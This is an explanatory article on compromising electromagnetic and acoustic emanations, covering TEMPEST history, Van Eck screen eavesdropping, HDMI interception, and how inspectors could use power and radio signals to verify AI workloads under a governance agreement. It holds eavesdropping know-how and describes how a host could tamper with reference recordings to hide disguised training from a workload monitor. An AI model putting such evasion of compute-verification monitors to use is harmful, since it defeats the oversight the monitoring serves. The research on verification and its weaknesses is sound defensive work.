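# Electromagnetic and acoustic emanations as close-range evidence of computation

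## How a working computer gives off signals, and what an inspector would ask of them

An emanation is an unintended signal from equipment, such as a radio wave, a magnetic field, a sound, or a disturbance on a wire. Every computer produces emanations while it runs, and they vary with the work it does. A compromising emanation is one from which someone can recover the information inside the machine. The National Security Agency gave the study and control of compromising emanations the code name TEMPEST, according to *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memorandum for a US senator. Academic researchers mostly use a broader term, side channel, for any physical by-product of a computation, including its timing and power use, that reveals something about it.

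Most of the public literature on these signals comes from work on spying and how to defend against it. More recently, researchers on AI governance have become interested, because an agreement to limit AI development would need some way to check what the other side's computers do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists sensors that an outside party might install, including a power meter on the supply line and sensors next to the racks that would pick up radio waves, sound or heat. The inspector would get readings from these sensors without relying on any chip or software that the operator controls.

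### Currents, fields and sound

A processor represents a bit as a voltage on a tiny piece of wiring. Changing a 0 to a 1 moves electric charge onto that wiring, and changing it back drains the charge away. Moving charge is a current, and every current has a magnetic field around it. The currents in a computer start and stop millions or billions of times a second, so their magnetic fields change just as fast. A changing magnetic field creates an electric field, which in turn creates a magnetic field as it changes, and part of the energy leaves the circuit as a radio wave.

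The link to the program runs through the power that the chip draws. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard formula for it:

P = αCV²f + P_static

Here C is the total capacitance of the logic (how much charge its wiring takes up per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and P_static is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. α is the fraction of the capacitance that toggles in a clock cycle. It depends on which instructions run and even on the numbers they handle, since multiplying by a long row of zeros flips few wires. The program therefore affects the current through α, and the current sets the strength of the field outside.

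*Injected and Leaked*, a 2026 paper on electromagnetic eavesdropping, treats the signal that reaches a receiver as the voltage inside the circuit after it has passed through a "transfer function", which describes how well the circuit acts as an unintended antenna and what lies between it and the receiver. The paper attributes the limited range of eavesdropping on newer machines to lower operating voltages, which weaken the signal at its source, and better shielding, which lets less of it through.

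Neither trend brings the signal to zero. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks and Discussion on their Case-Progressing Potential* (2019) notes that manufacturers try to minimise stray emissions but cannot avoid them entirely. The law does not require them to eliminate emissions either. At frequencies above 1 GHz, US rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) allow a home computer to produce a field of 150 microvolts per metre at a distance of 10 m. A machine well below this limit can still emit informative signals, because the limit exists to protect radio reception.

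The same changes in current also produce sound. In a coil, the magnetic field pushes the turns of wire against each other, and the core stretches very slightly as it magnetises. Many ceramic capacitors change shape a little when the voltage across them changes, which flexes the circuit board and makes it act as a sounding board. *TEMPEST@Home*, by Davidov and Oldenburg, gives capacitor whine and relay clicks as everyday examples of equipment revealing its internal state. Fan noise reflects the workload less directly. The blades pass at a steady rate, so a seven-bladed fan at 3,000 revolutions a minute produces a tone at 350 Hz, and the controller raises the speed when the chip gets hot. Heat takes seconds or longer to build up, so fan noise lags behind the workload and smooths out its brief changes.

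The remaining route is the power cable. When a machine suddenly draws more current, the voltage on the wiring that feeds it drops by the extra current times the wiring's impedance. For example, 10 extra amperes through a tenth of an ohm lower the voltage by one volt. Other equipment on the circuit gets the same voltage drop, which is why lights flicker when a heater comes on. Engineers use the term "conducted emanation" for a signal that leaves along a wire or pipe. The capacitors in a computer's power supply smooth out the fastest changes before they reach the wall socket, so a sensor near the chip captures far more detail than one at the building's meter.

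### How activity modulates a steady signal

Some of the strongest emanations come from parts that emit a signal whatever the program is doing. A clock, for instance, gives off a radio signal at the fixed rate at which it ticks. Computing activity makes this steady signal (the carrier) stronger or weaker, which is called amplitude modulation. Speech varies the strength of an AM radio station's transmission in much the same way.

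In *FASE*, Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015) developed a method for finding such carriers among the thousands of signals that a computer emits. They ran a small program that alternated between two activities, such as reading from main memory and reading from the processor's cache, 43,300 times a second. If this alternation modulates a carrier, two extra peaks called sidebands appear in the spectrum, 43.3 kHz below and above the carrier (at 980.2 and 1,066.8 kHz for a carrier at 1,023.5 kHz). They repeated the measurement at four more alternation rates, each 500 cycles a second faster than the last. Sidebands that the program causes move by 500 Hz each time, whereas a radio station's signal stays at the same frequency. The test worked without shielding in a city with hundreds of stations nearby, using a loop antenna 30 cm from the computer.

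Voltage regulators were one main source. A regulator lowers a 12-volt supply to the one or two volts that chips need by switching it on and off a few hundred thousand times a second, leaving it on for only a small part of each cycle. When the memory draws more current, the output voltage sags and the regulator lengthens the "on" part to compensate. In one desktop computer, this changed the strength of a signal at 315 kHz and its multiples (630 kHz, 945 kHz and so on). The processor cores had their own regulator at a different frequency, so a listener could follow memory and processor separately.

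The signal from memory clocks grew stronger with more memory traffic, while the signal from memory refresh grew weaker. Memory chips need a refresh command about every 7.8 microseconds, which produces a signal at 128 kHz and its multiples. Heavy traffic delays the commands and makes their timing irregular, so the signal is strongest when the memory is idle. Callan and colleagues also detected weak signals at the processor's clock frequency, but these did not vary with processor activity. A receiver's output therefore means little until someone has identified the component that produced it.

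### Near field, far field and the cost of distance

Close to a source, most of the energy in its field flows out and back with every cycle. Further out, the part that has broken away as a radio wave dominates. For a source much smaller than the wavelength λ, the usual boundary between this near field and the far field lies at

r = λ/2π

which is the distance at which the different terms in the equation for the field are equally large. The wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency. At 20 kHz it is 15 km, so the near field extends to about 2.4 km. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm and the near field ends after about 1 cm.

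Both low and high frequencies matter for AI hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current into a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models, and found that the pattern of AI work lies mostly below about 20 kHz. An ordinary site lies entirely within the near field of the magnetic field this current produces. The same activity also modulates the GPU's faster components, and in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up that modulation by radio at around 5 GHz. At that frequency, everything beyond the circuit board is in the far field.

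The near field of a small current loop weakens with the cube of distance, so at ten times the distance it is a thousandth as strong. A radio wave's field is inversely proportional to distance, so it falls only to a tenth. In decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which each factor of 10 in field strength is 20 dB, the loop's near field falls by 60 dB for every tenfold increase in distance and the radio wave's field by 20 dB.

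Whether a sensor can use what is left depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the wanted signal compared with everything else the sensor picks up. "Everything else" includes broadcasts, the receiver's own electronics and other computers. Jaikaran and Benson note that a data centre gives some protection as a side effect, since many machines running at once mask one another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two signals both stand 70 dB above the noise at 10 cm:

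| Distance | Magnetic near field, 20 kHz | Radio wave, 5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 70 dB above noise | 70 dB above noise |
| 1 m | 10 dB above | 50 dB above |
| 10 m | 50 dB below | 30 dB above |
| 100 m | 110 dB below | 10 dB above |

Averaging can recover a signal below the noise if the signal repeats and the receiver can line up the repetitions, because it strengthens the signal relative to the noise. Making up 20 dB takes a hundred repetitions, and making up 60 dB takes a million. Moving a magnetic sensor from 1 m to 10 m weakens the signal by 60 dB, so it multiplies the listening time by a million.

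Real equipment follows these rules only roughly. Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu (2017), in *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*, measured the emissions of a small circuit board at distances of up to 3 m. At 215 kHz, well inside the near field, they expected the cube law, but a mixture of square and cube terms fitted the data, giving a loss of between 40 and 60 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. Above 1 GHz the simple radio law held. The sidebands that carried the program's activity were 20 to 30 dB weaker than the clock signal but still 20 to 30 dB above the noise floor. This was a favourable case, with one processor repeating one pattern and nothing else active on the chip.

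US regulators face the same problem when they convert a measurement from one distance to another. Under the eCFR's *§ 15.31 Measurement standards*, engineers assume that a signal at 30 MHz or above falls by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. Below 30 MHz, they either assume 40 dB or calculate the figure from measurements at two or more distances. In its *Request for Further Comment and Further Notice of Proposed Rule Making* (2009) on data signals on overhead power lines, the FCC reported considerable variation from site to site and asked whether 30 dB would be a better assumption for those lines. A data centre is also full of long wires, which radiate differently from small loops, so an inspector would do well to measure the fall-off on site.

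### Four questions for an inspector

What someone could learn from these signals comes down to four questions, roughly in rising order of difficulty:

1. Is equipment running?
2. How much is it running?
3. What kind of work is it doing?
4. What is the content of that work?

To detect that a machine is on, an inspector needs only a recognisable carrier signal and can average the sensor's readings for as long as they like. Detecting a voltage regulator's signal proves that something is switched on, but a machine could still be running if no signal rises above the noise where the sensor is placed.

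An inspector can easily measure how much power a computer draws, but it is hard to infer from this how much arithmetic it did. Kimpson and colleagues cite component figures for an older generation of chips that range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation, depending on the number format and where the data is stored. The operator chooses both, and a power meter does not show these choices. For one type of GPU, the researchers calculated that in the worst case a power trace could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It fell to 0.059 under the strictest extra conditions they considered, such as letting the inspector re-run the declared work.

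The kind of work may be easier to establish than the amount, because it shows in the rhythm of the signal. AI training (using data to adjust a model's parameters) repeats a cycle that ends in a parameter update, while inference, the use of a finished model, has no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using a probe on the power cable of a single GPU.

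Recovering content, such as an encryption key, the text on a screen or the design of a model, requires much more information from the signal. Claude Shannon's formula from information theory gives the maximum rate of any channel as B·log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the signal-to-noise power ratio. For the magnetic signal in the table, which has a bandwidth of 20 kHz, the maximum is about 465,000 bits per second at 10 cm and 0.3 at 10 m. The lower rate might be enough to tell within a minute whether a machine is on, but it is far too slow to recover a document.

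### The inspector and the eavesdropper

Nearly all the experiments on emanations assume an eavesdropper. Xiao and colleagues imagine one who poses as maintenance staff and walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office with a receiver in a backpack. This eavesdropper cannot touch the equipment and has to prepare elsewhere. According to Jaikaran and Benson, success probably requires knowing beforehand what type of device is producing the signal and where its information is going. The eavesdropper can tolerate some mistakes, because a stolen model design with a few layers wrong is still useful and the victim usually has no idea that anyone is listening.

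An agreement could give an inspector legal access, which would remove most of the distance problem. The inspector can place their own probe on the cable and leave it there for months. They can also ask for reference machines, or for recordings of known work on the host's own hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp expect such a probe to need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, so the host would have to accept a lot of intrusion. The host will still have secrets to protect, and the inspector may have to promise not to collect the content that an eavesdropper would want.

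False alarms matter far more to the inspector, because each one is a potential accusation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs and a probe on each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy GPU is uncertain, because the one tested ran inference for less than half an hour and was idle the rest of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, in that it shows the GPU ran something unlike its declaration and starts an inquiry that may well end in an innocent explanation.

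The host knows that the inspection is coming and controls the software, the clocks and the timing of the work. It can even tamper with the reference recordings. In Kimpson's tests, including 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of disguised training. The monitor still raised no alarm on declared work and caught undisguised training almost every time, so a routine check with a known training run would have found nothing wrong. Kimpson advises that the inspector witness the recording of the reference, under conditions in which the operator cannot train.

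## The wartime cipher machine behind TEMPEST

Content is the hardest thing to recover from emanations, but a researcher recovered it in the first known case in the United States. During the Second World War, he was testing a cipher device called the 131-B2 at a Bell Telephone laboratory. Each time the device stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab. When he examined the spikes more closely, he found he could read the message the machine was enciphering.

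The story comes from the NSA's *TEMPEST*, an article in the summer 1972 issue of the agency's journal *Cryptologic Spectrum*. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, names Jeffrey Friedman as the author. David Boak gave a longer version in lectures he wrote in 1966 for new NSA employees, which the agency revised as *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973). Whole passages of the two texts match almost word for word, so they count as a single source. Boak had seen some of Bell's memoranda and reports from the time.

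### How the mixer leaked

A teletypewriter of the period sent each character as five units, each either on (1) or off (0). The 131-B2 was a mixer, which combined every unit of the message with a unit of secret key. The key came from a punched tape used only once, or from a key generator called SIGTOT. In the usual scheme, two equal units give 0 and two different units give 1. In the standard teletypewriter code A is 11000 and F is 10110, so an A enciphered with the key character F becomes 01110, which is C. Someone who intercepts the C can't tell which character was sent, because with the right key any character could have produced it. If the key tape is random and never reused, mathematical analysis cannot break the cipher.

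The spikes came from relays (switches worked by electromagnets) inside the equipment. The relays opened and closed to form the characters, and each operation gave off a small pulse. Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST* explains that the five relays representing an input character did not operate at the same moment, so their pulses came out one after another. A listener could tell which relays had operated and read the A directly, without the key.

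Bell had sold the machine to the military as secure, then told the Army's Signal Corps that it wasn't. The Signal Corps doubted that anyone could use such tiny signals outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from a Signal Corps cryptocentre about 80 feet (24 m) away, where staff enciphered messages. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plain text.

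The test was fair in some ways, since the engineers worked from another building, in a large city, against a working cryptocentre. But they had an advantage few spies would have, because their own company had made the machine. Neither account gives the number of attempts or of machines running across the street. The NSA article adds that other teams had rarely matched the engineers' speed. According to Boak, by the time of his lectures an eavesdropper could sometimes amplify the signal and feed it straight into a teletypewriter, which printed the message as it was sent.

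### Shielding, filtering and masking

Over the next six months or so, Bell Labs found that the signals could escape as radio waves, as currents along power and signal lines, and as magnetic fields. Boak considered the magnetic fields very hard to suppress but not much of a threat, because even strong ones disappeared within 30 feet or so. The Varick Street engineers were well beyond that distance, so they were presumably picking up radio waves or signals carried along wiring.

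Bell suggested three remedies, which are still the basic ones:

- **Shielding** puts a metal barrier around the source, against radio waves and magnetic fields.
- **Filtering** blocks unwanted signals on the lines that leave the machine.
- **Masking** hides the signal under other electrical noise.

All three were difficult because the emanations ranged in frequency from almost direct current to gigahertz and differed from machine to machine. Boak told his students that five copies of one model might each radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and that a single machine could change from day to day with the humidity or as its contacts wore. A shield or filter therefore had to work across nearly the whole range. Filters became big, heavy and expensive, and a filter on the signal line had to pass the enciphered message while blocking traces of the plaintext. Masking noise would have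 had to cover the whole spectrum, and the government's radio advisers objected to anything that might spoil television pictures or interrupt aircraft beacons.

The variation between copies can also make it harder to identify equipment by its emanations. A reference recording from one machine may not match another of the same model, or even the same machine a few months later.

Bell built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1, with both shielding and filtering, but the Signal Corps refused it. Bell had almost completely enclosed the machine to contain the signals, and the enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and kept operators away from some of the controls. The army also would have had to ship every mixer back for rebuilding, because it could not send units a kit to install themselves.

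The Signal Corps warned commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres, so the zone extended only about 50 feet from the middle. Bell's engineers had read the Varick Street traffic from about 80 feet away, so this precaution might not have stopped the demonstration that prompted it.

### Two hundred feet or ten machines

After the war, people left, files were dispersed or destroyed, and the problem was forgotten. In 1951 the CIA was experimenting with the same mixer and found that it could read plain text about a quarter of a mile (400 m) down the signal line. A wire guides the signal along its length instead of letting it spread in all directions, which helps to explain why the signal could be read so much further away than 80 feet. Filters on the power and signal lines suppressed this leak fairly well but did not weaken the radio waves.

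The first of many policies on radiation followed in a letter to US signals intelligence sites, which Boak tentatively dates to November 1953. Each site had to control the ground for 200 feet (61 m) in all directions, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or obtain a waiver.

The NSA article calls the 200-foot distance "quite arbitrary". Nobody had evidence that interception became impractical at that distance. Officials chose it because they thought it was the largest zone most sites could maintain, and they knew that interception from there would be very difficult with the receivers of the day. A radio wave weakens by only about 8 dB between 80 and 200 feet, so a somewhat better antenna or receiver could make up the difference.

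The ten-machine rule relied on masking. If ten machines emit equally strong signals, each signal is about 9.5 dB weaker than the other nine combined. But masking works only if the signals overlap, and Boak's remark about copies radiating at different frequencies suggests that a patient listener could sometimes have separated them.

Masking also fails when one machine emits much more strongly than the rest, so anyone relying on a crowd of machines to hide one of them needs to know how strongly each emits. Around 1960, government testers examined the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter, and found that it and similar devices emitted the strongest radio waves of any equipment widely used for classified work. An ordinary teletypewriter was hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet, but Flexowriters were typically readable at more than 1,000 feet and in some cases at 3,200 feet (975 m), even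 in electrically noisy surroundings. In one test, a van full of receivers started close to an NSA building where dozens of machines were running. Most of the signals faded as the van drove away, but at about 600 feet the crew could still read a device called a Justowriter.

By 1958 the military had started to set limits for the equipment as well as the ground around it. A joint policy set the objective of not processing classified information on machines that radiated beyond 50 feet, its figure for the area a typical site controlled. Boak calls that number "somewhat arbitrary" too, but designers needed a limit to work to. An accompanying standard, NAG-1, specified how to measure emanations and gave curves that a machine's readings had to stay below.

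Where an eavesdropper could get close, the NSA recommended shielding the entire room. People disliked working in steel boxes, and an early one was nicknamed the "Meat Locker". The rooms were also expensive. The one that protected the NSA's production of keys and codes cost $134,000. The Navy had a shielded room of similar size for its computers and, according to Boak, left the door open most of the time.

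### Counting rotors and listening to keys

While dealing with the mixer, the NSA began to test its other cipher machines and found that every one radiated. Rotor machines, which encipher letters by passing a current through a set of wired wheels, also leaked information through the power line. Some of the wheels turn after each letter, and moving more wheels takes more power, so the voltage on the line fluctuated with the number of wheels in motion. The agency called this power-line modulation.

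In a cipher machine whose key determines which rotors move, the number of moving rotors reveals something about the key. Boak recounts that in the late 1940s a colleague, Ryon Page, heard rotor machines clunking as he walked past a cryptocentre and wondered what an enemy could do with a count of the moving rotors. Analysts concluded that the effect on security would be bad, and filed their assessment away. In terms of an inspector's four questions, a measurement of how much a machine was doing also gave a clue to the content. A host could reasonably object that a sensor an inspector describes as measuring only activity might also reveal content.

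The engineers had trouble removing even simple patterns. By 1955 they had modified some teletypewriters so that the relays operated at the same time, giving one spike per character instead of five. The height of the spike still changed with the character, and analysts could still read it quickly. If the relays had been identical, the height would have shown only how many had operated, and the ten characters that used two relays would have looked the same. Perhaps the relays differed slightly, or the analysts filled the gaps from their knowledge of the language. Engineers also tried a ten-wire system designed to make every character's signal look the same, but could not keep it in balance. They tried hydraulics instead of electricity, but that was too cumbersome.

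The NSA next examined sound and found most acoustic emanations difficult to exploit from outside the room. Even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled the recording. Directional microphones worked at hundreds of feet if they had a clear line of sight. Inside the room, an ordinary microphone or a telephone left off the hook could be enough. Soundproofing with acoustic tiles helped eavesdroppers, because the tiles absorbed echoes that would have blurred the recording.

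Boak played his students a recording of the keyboard of the KL-15, a small cipher device whose keys each made a recognisable sound. A telephone handset picked up the sound from only a few feet away, and a secure line then carried it about 25 miles.

### What the censors removed

The public version of the article has headings for "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies" with nothing readable under them, and almost all of a passage on the KL-7 cipher machine is missing. Boak's lecture, which a government appeals panel released in fuller form in 2015, explains the third heading. An anomaly is a trace of the plain text that gets into the enciphered transmission itself, for example as a slight change in the timing or shape of its pulses. The trace could travel as far as the transmission did, so an eavesdropper could study it at leisure in a laboratory at home. The NSA had collected samples of US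 transmissions for several years and had no proven case of an anomaly in real traffic.

Boak counts eight phenomena. Six are radio waves, conducted signals, magnetic fields, power-line modulation, sound and anomalies, and the other two are probably seismics and flooding, which appear as headings. He mentions about half a dozen more without describing them.

NACSIM 5000, a 1982 introduction to TEMPEST, was also released only in part. Kuhn found in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* that the US test standards released by 2005 contained only terminology and test methods that were already known. The public record therefore contains good anecdotes about what leaked and at what distance, but few of the signal levels outsiders would need to check them.

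### Evidence that anyone was listening

In 1962 a US officer in Japan made a routine inspection of the 200-foot zone around his cryptocentre. A hospital controlled by the Japanese government stood across the street, about 100 feet away. He saw an antenna concealed under the eaves of a carport there, with wires running through a solid wall. By the next day it had disappeared. All the television antennas on the hospital roof pointed towards Tokyo except one, which pointed at the cryptocentre.

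Two years later, searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow. They also found a large metal grid buried in the cement of the ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it, and another wire ending in a mesh of hair-thin strands. The NSA article raises the question of what these were for, but the released text doesn't answer it. The article also cites 1954 Soviet rules on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters caused less interference. An obvious explanation is that Soviet officials already knew teletypewriters leaked information.

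These finds are good evidence that someone was trying, but not that anyone succeeded, since neither text describes a recovered recording or a message known to have leaked this way. The NSA reported that, in its best judgement, the Moscow embassy's cipher work had been safe because shielded rooms were already in place. Boak thought that very few US sites were probably under attack, and that any success was fragmentary, expensive and usually risky. He based this partly on the agency's own attempts to recover intelligence from American sites. Stolen keys, disloyal staff and messages sent without encryption were cheaper sources. He expected the threat to grow as those sources became less available, and noted a modest trend towards the technique in US signals intelligence.

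### Why relays were easy to read

In late 1956 the Naval Research Laboratory produced a circuit that operated at one or two volts instead of the 60 or 120 used in the old machines, with currents in microamperes instead of milliamperes. The NSA built it into several hundred mixers, along with light shielding and filtering. Components whose signals had in theory been exploitable at half a mile were now undetectable beyond 20 feet. For a radio wave, the difference between those distances is about 42 dB, which is about the same reduction as lowering 120 volts to one.

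Many users did not adopt the improvement. Communications staff worried that low voltages would be unreliable over long cables and through switchboards, so the NSA made them optional. Almost all installations went ahead without full suppression, including those for CRITICOMM, the network for urgent intelligence reports. *US Navy Teletype Equipment and Emanations Security* likewise lists both high-level and low-level teletypewriters as CRITICOMM types.

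The machines were also slow. A teletypewriter running at 60 words a minute, a common speed at the time, sent about six characters a second, and each of the five units in a character lasted about 22 milliseconds. A listener had ample time to tell one pulse from the next and had to record only about 30 bits a second to capture everything.

Kuhn notes that electromechanical devices have since vanished and signal frequencies have risen by several orders of magnitude. The memory of a current AI chip delivers trillions of bytes a second, with many wires switching at once. A channel that could carry an entire wartime message would carry almost none of that data.

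## Reading a screen by radio, from van Eck's 1985 experiment to HDMI cables

A computer screen handles far more data than a teletypewriter, but its circuits redraw the picture dozens of times a second even if nothing has changed, so an eavesdropper who misses part of the picture can catch it on the next pass. In 1985 Wim van Eck, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company PTT, showed that an outsider in a parked car could read a screen by radio. People now call the technique Van Eck phreaking.

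Van Eck used an ordinary television to read a screen's radio signals. According to van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), the common view at the time was that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could do this.

### How a television picked up the picture

In a cathode-ray tube, an electron beam sweeps line by line down the inside of the screen, and the coating there glows where the beam hits it. The video signal switches the beam on for a bright dot and off for a dark one. To control the beam, the terminal amplifies this signal from the few volts of its logic circuits to several hundred volts. The terminal amplifies no other data signal this much, so the video signal dominates what the terminal radiates.

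The terminal that van Eck measured produced about 11 million dots a second. The pulses that form the dots have sharp edges, which contain frequencies far above the dot rate. These components get weaker as the frequency rises, but the circuits also become better antennas, and the two effects roughly cancel up to several hundred megahertz. Copies of the video signal therefore appear throughout the television bands. A black-and-white television is designed to receive a radio signal whose strength follows the brightness along each line, and each copy is close to that. The main difference is that a television shows a strong signal as dark, so bright letters on the terminal appeared as dark letters on a light background.

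The television also needs pulses that mark the start of each line and each picture. Broadcasters send them, but a terminal doesn't emit them in a form that a television can use, so the picture slides sideways and rolls. Van Eck fed in substitute pulses from an adjustable oscillator running at the line rate, 15 to 20 kHz. A divider then produced the picture rate by dividing the line rate by the number of lines. The add-on cost about $15, and van Eck thought any electronics hobbyist could build it in a few days. Some terminals ran so close to television rates that they needed no add-on. PTT's radio inspectors had received complaints from people whose televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

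With a simple antenna, van Eck got a clear picture at about 50 m from terminals in plastic cases and 10 m from those in metal ones. The paper's better-known figures, 1 km and 200 m, are estimates. Going from 50 m to 1 km weakens a radio wave by 26 dB. Van Eck expected a directional antenna to recover at least 10 dB of that and nearby reflecting objects up to 3 dB. The remaining 13 dB or so would have to come from tuning to frequencies between the television bands, where the terminals radiated most strongly. Resonances raised the emission by up to 15 dB at some frequencies, so 1 km is plausible for a strongly radiating terminal in a place with little radio interference, but van Eck did not report a picture at that distance.

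The practical trials were less precise but more persuasive. Van Eck's team parked a car outside a building where someone was using a word processor, and photographed the text on the television. In February 1985 they repeated this in London with the BBC, using a van with a 10 m mast. Many people watched the team work, but nobody asked what they were doing.

None of the terminals exceeded the radio interference limits then under discussion. Van Eck also tested the idea behind the American ten-machine rule, that a roomful of equipment masks the emissions of each machine, and found that it did not work for terminals. Even two terminals of the same model had resonances at different frequencies, so a listener could tune to one and exclude the other. De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch have since proposed a way to reconstruct video when several displays leak at once, in *A Quantitative Approach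 to Eavesdrop Video Display Systems*.

### How much repetition helps

Suppose that a bright dot adds 1 microvolt to the signal at the antenna, while the noise fluctuates by about 4 microvolts. Nobody could see the dot in a single picture. Now add up 64 pictures. The dot is in the same place each time, so it contributes 64 microvolts. The noise pushes the total up about as often as down, so its sum grows only with the square root of the number of pictures, to 4 × √64 = 32 microvolts. The signal-to-noise ratio has risen from 0.25 to 2, an improvement of 18 dB, and at 60 pictures a second the recording takes just over a second. In general, for N pictures:

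signal-to-noise ratio after averaging = √N × signal-to-noise ratio of one picture

For a radio wave, averaging 64 pictures could in principle let the listener move eight times further away.

The picture has to stay still during that time, and the listener has to know the repetition rate very precisely. If the assumed rate is slightly wrong, each picture lands a little to one side of the last and the text smears. To keep the drift below one pixel over N pictures, the relative error in the rate must be smaller than 1/(N × P), where P is the number of pixels in a picture, including the invisible margins. For 30 pictures of 800 by 525 pixels, that is about 8 parts in 100 million. A receiver can find the rate by comparing the recording with a delayed copy of itself and finding the delay that gives the best match.

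This precision also explains why other screens do little to hide the target. The signal from a monitor with a slightly different refresh rate drifts from frame to frame, so averaging the frames blurs it to grey. Kuhn made the flat-panel recordings described below in an unshielded office building with more than a hundred other computers running.

### From picture tubes to digital cables

By the late 1990s, monitors no longer switched the beam off between neighbouring bright dots, so a horizontal stroke produced only a pulse at each end. Text stayed vulnerable because most letters are recognisable from their vertical strokes. In *Soft Tempest* (1998), Kuhn and Anderson used a small test receiver from the late 1980s, little more than a modified television. Their monitor drew lines four times too fast for it, so the receiver split the picture into four columns, and ordinary text was visible but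 unreadable. A test pattern of fine vertical stripes still showed up clearly in other rooms more than 20 m away. They reported that distance only for detecting this strong pattern and gave no error rate for text.

Their more important finding was that software can control the emanation. Grey made of alternating black and white dots looks plain to the user but radiates strongly, whereas a uniform grey hardly radiates. They used this difference to make a monitor send "Cambridge" to the receiver while displaying "Oxford" on the screen. They also removed the finest 30% of horizontal detail from a font. Users could barely see the change, but the text disappeared from the receiver even with the antenna right next to the monitor.

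Flat-panel displays can also be read by radio, although many people assumed they would end the problem because they have no electron beam and work at low voltages. In *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (2004), Kuhn tested a Toshiba laptop and found that the signal came from about 30 cm of cable running through the hinge, while the panel itself emitted nothing significant. Such cables send each bit over a pair of wires with opposite voltages. The fields of the two wires should cancel, but the wires are never perfectly matched, so a little of the signal escapes.

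At 3 m, the text was readable in a single picture, and averaging 16 made it clearer. Kuhn then moved the antenna to a distance of 10 m, with two offices and three plasterboard walls in between. Twelve pictures, recorded in 160 milliseconds, gave an easily readable window of text. The signal was 18 dB weaker than at 3 m. Distance accounted for about 10 dB of that, and each wall for 2 or 3 dB.

Kuhn also read a desktop monitor's DVI cable at 3 m by averaging five pictures. DVI and its successor HDMI turn every 8-bit colour value into a 10-bit code, so the strength of the received signal depends on the bit pattern and has no simple relation to brightness. Black text on white came through much more weakly than a pair of greys Kuhn picked for their codes. Filling the less significant bits of each colour with random values hid the text. These values repeated with the picture, so averaging could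 not remove them. Kuhn judged readability by eye and did not measure error rates.

That defence has since become less effective. Older receivers recorded only the radio wave's strength, not its phase, the point it had reached in its cycle. Erdeljan and Kuhn (2024), in *Benefits of Coherent Demodulation for Eavesdropping on HDMI Emissions*, kept the phase while averaging 30 pictures, half a second's worth, from a small computer's HDMI cable 5 m away. Two greys that were almost impossible to tell apart by strength were clearly different in phase, and text became identifiable despite four random bits in every colour value. Keeping the phase requires more exact timing, to within a few parts in a billion in this set-up. Their error rates are for telling two colours apart pixel by pixel, not for reading characters.

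Varying a screen's clock frequency can also be a defence. For *Compromising Emanations of LCD TV Sets* (2013), Kuhn placed an antenna 1 to 2 m from four televisions. Three gave clear signals without averaging. The signal from the fourth, which had a ring of magnetic material around its internal cable, was barely recognisable beyond that distance. Three of the four sets swept their clock frequency up and down by 1 or 2%, in one case almost 30,000 times a second. Manufacturers do this to spread the emission over more frequencies and pass interference tests, but it also makes averaging much harder. *An Analysis of Electromagnetic Signatures* (2024) describes a form of averaging that partly overcomes this problem.

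### Deep-TEMPEST and the work since

A neural network can make up for some of what the receiver misses. Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, trained one to turn HDMI leakage back into the picture on the screen. They picked up the leakage at 324 MHz with a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that leaves most of the processing to a computer. The cable carried over a billion bits a second for each primary colour, while the radio took at most 50 million samples a second. Each sample therefore blended many bits, which no calculation could have separated. The network instead learned from examples of web pages and documents which pictures were likely.

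They measured success by running character-recognition software on the original picture and on the recovered one, and counting the characters that differed. Existing eavesdropping software had an error rate of 92%. The network brought this down to 35% when they trained it only on real recordings, and to 30% when they trained it on simulated signals first. With the simulated signals, a tenth of the real recordings was enough to reach 35%.

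A person can often read prose with 30% of the letters wrong, but an eight-character password would come out right only about 6% of the time if errors were independent. The network also depended heavily on its training. In simulation, its error rate rose to 49% on fonts it had not seen, until further training brought it back down. The rate was 50% in one example at a different screen resolution. Fernández and colleagues give no antenna distance beyond "somewhat close to the cable", so their result doesn't show that the network extends the range.

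The best recent evidence on range comes from De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch, whose 2020 paper *Differential Signaling Compromises Video Information Security* reports reconstructing images from 10 m away for several set-ups, including an ultra-high-definition display and two notebooks. Fernández and colleagues also cite another 2020 paper in which the same group reported eavesdropping on a high-definition display from 80 m.

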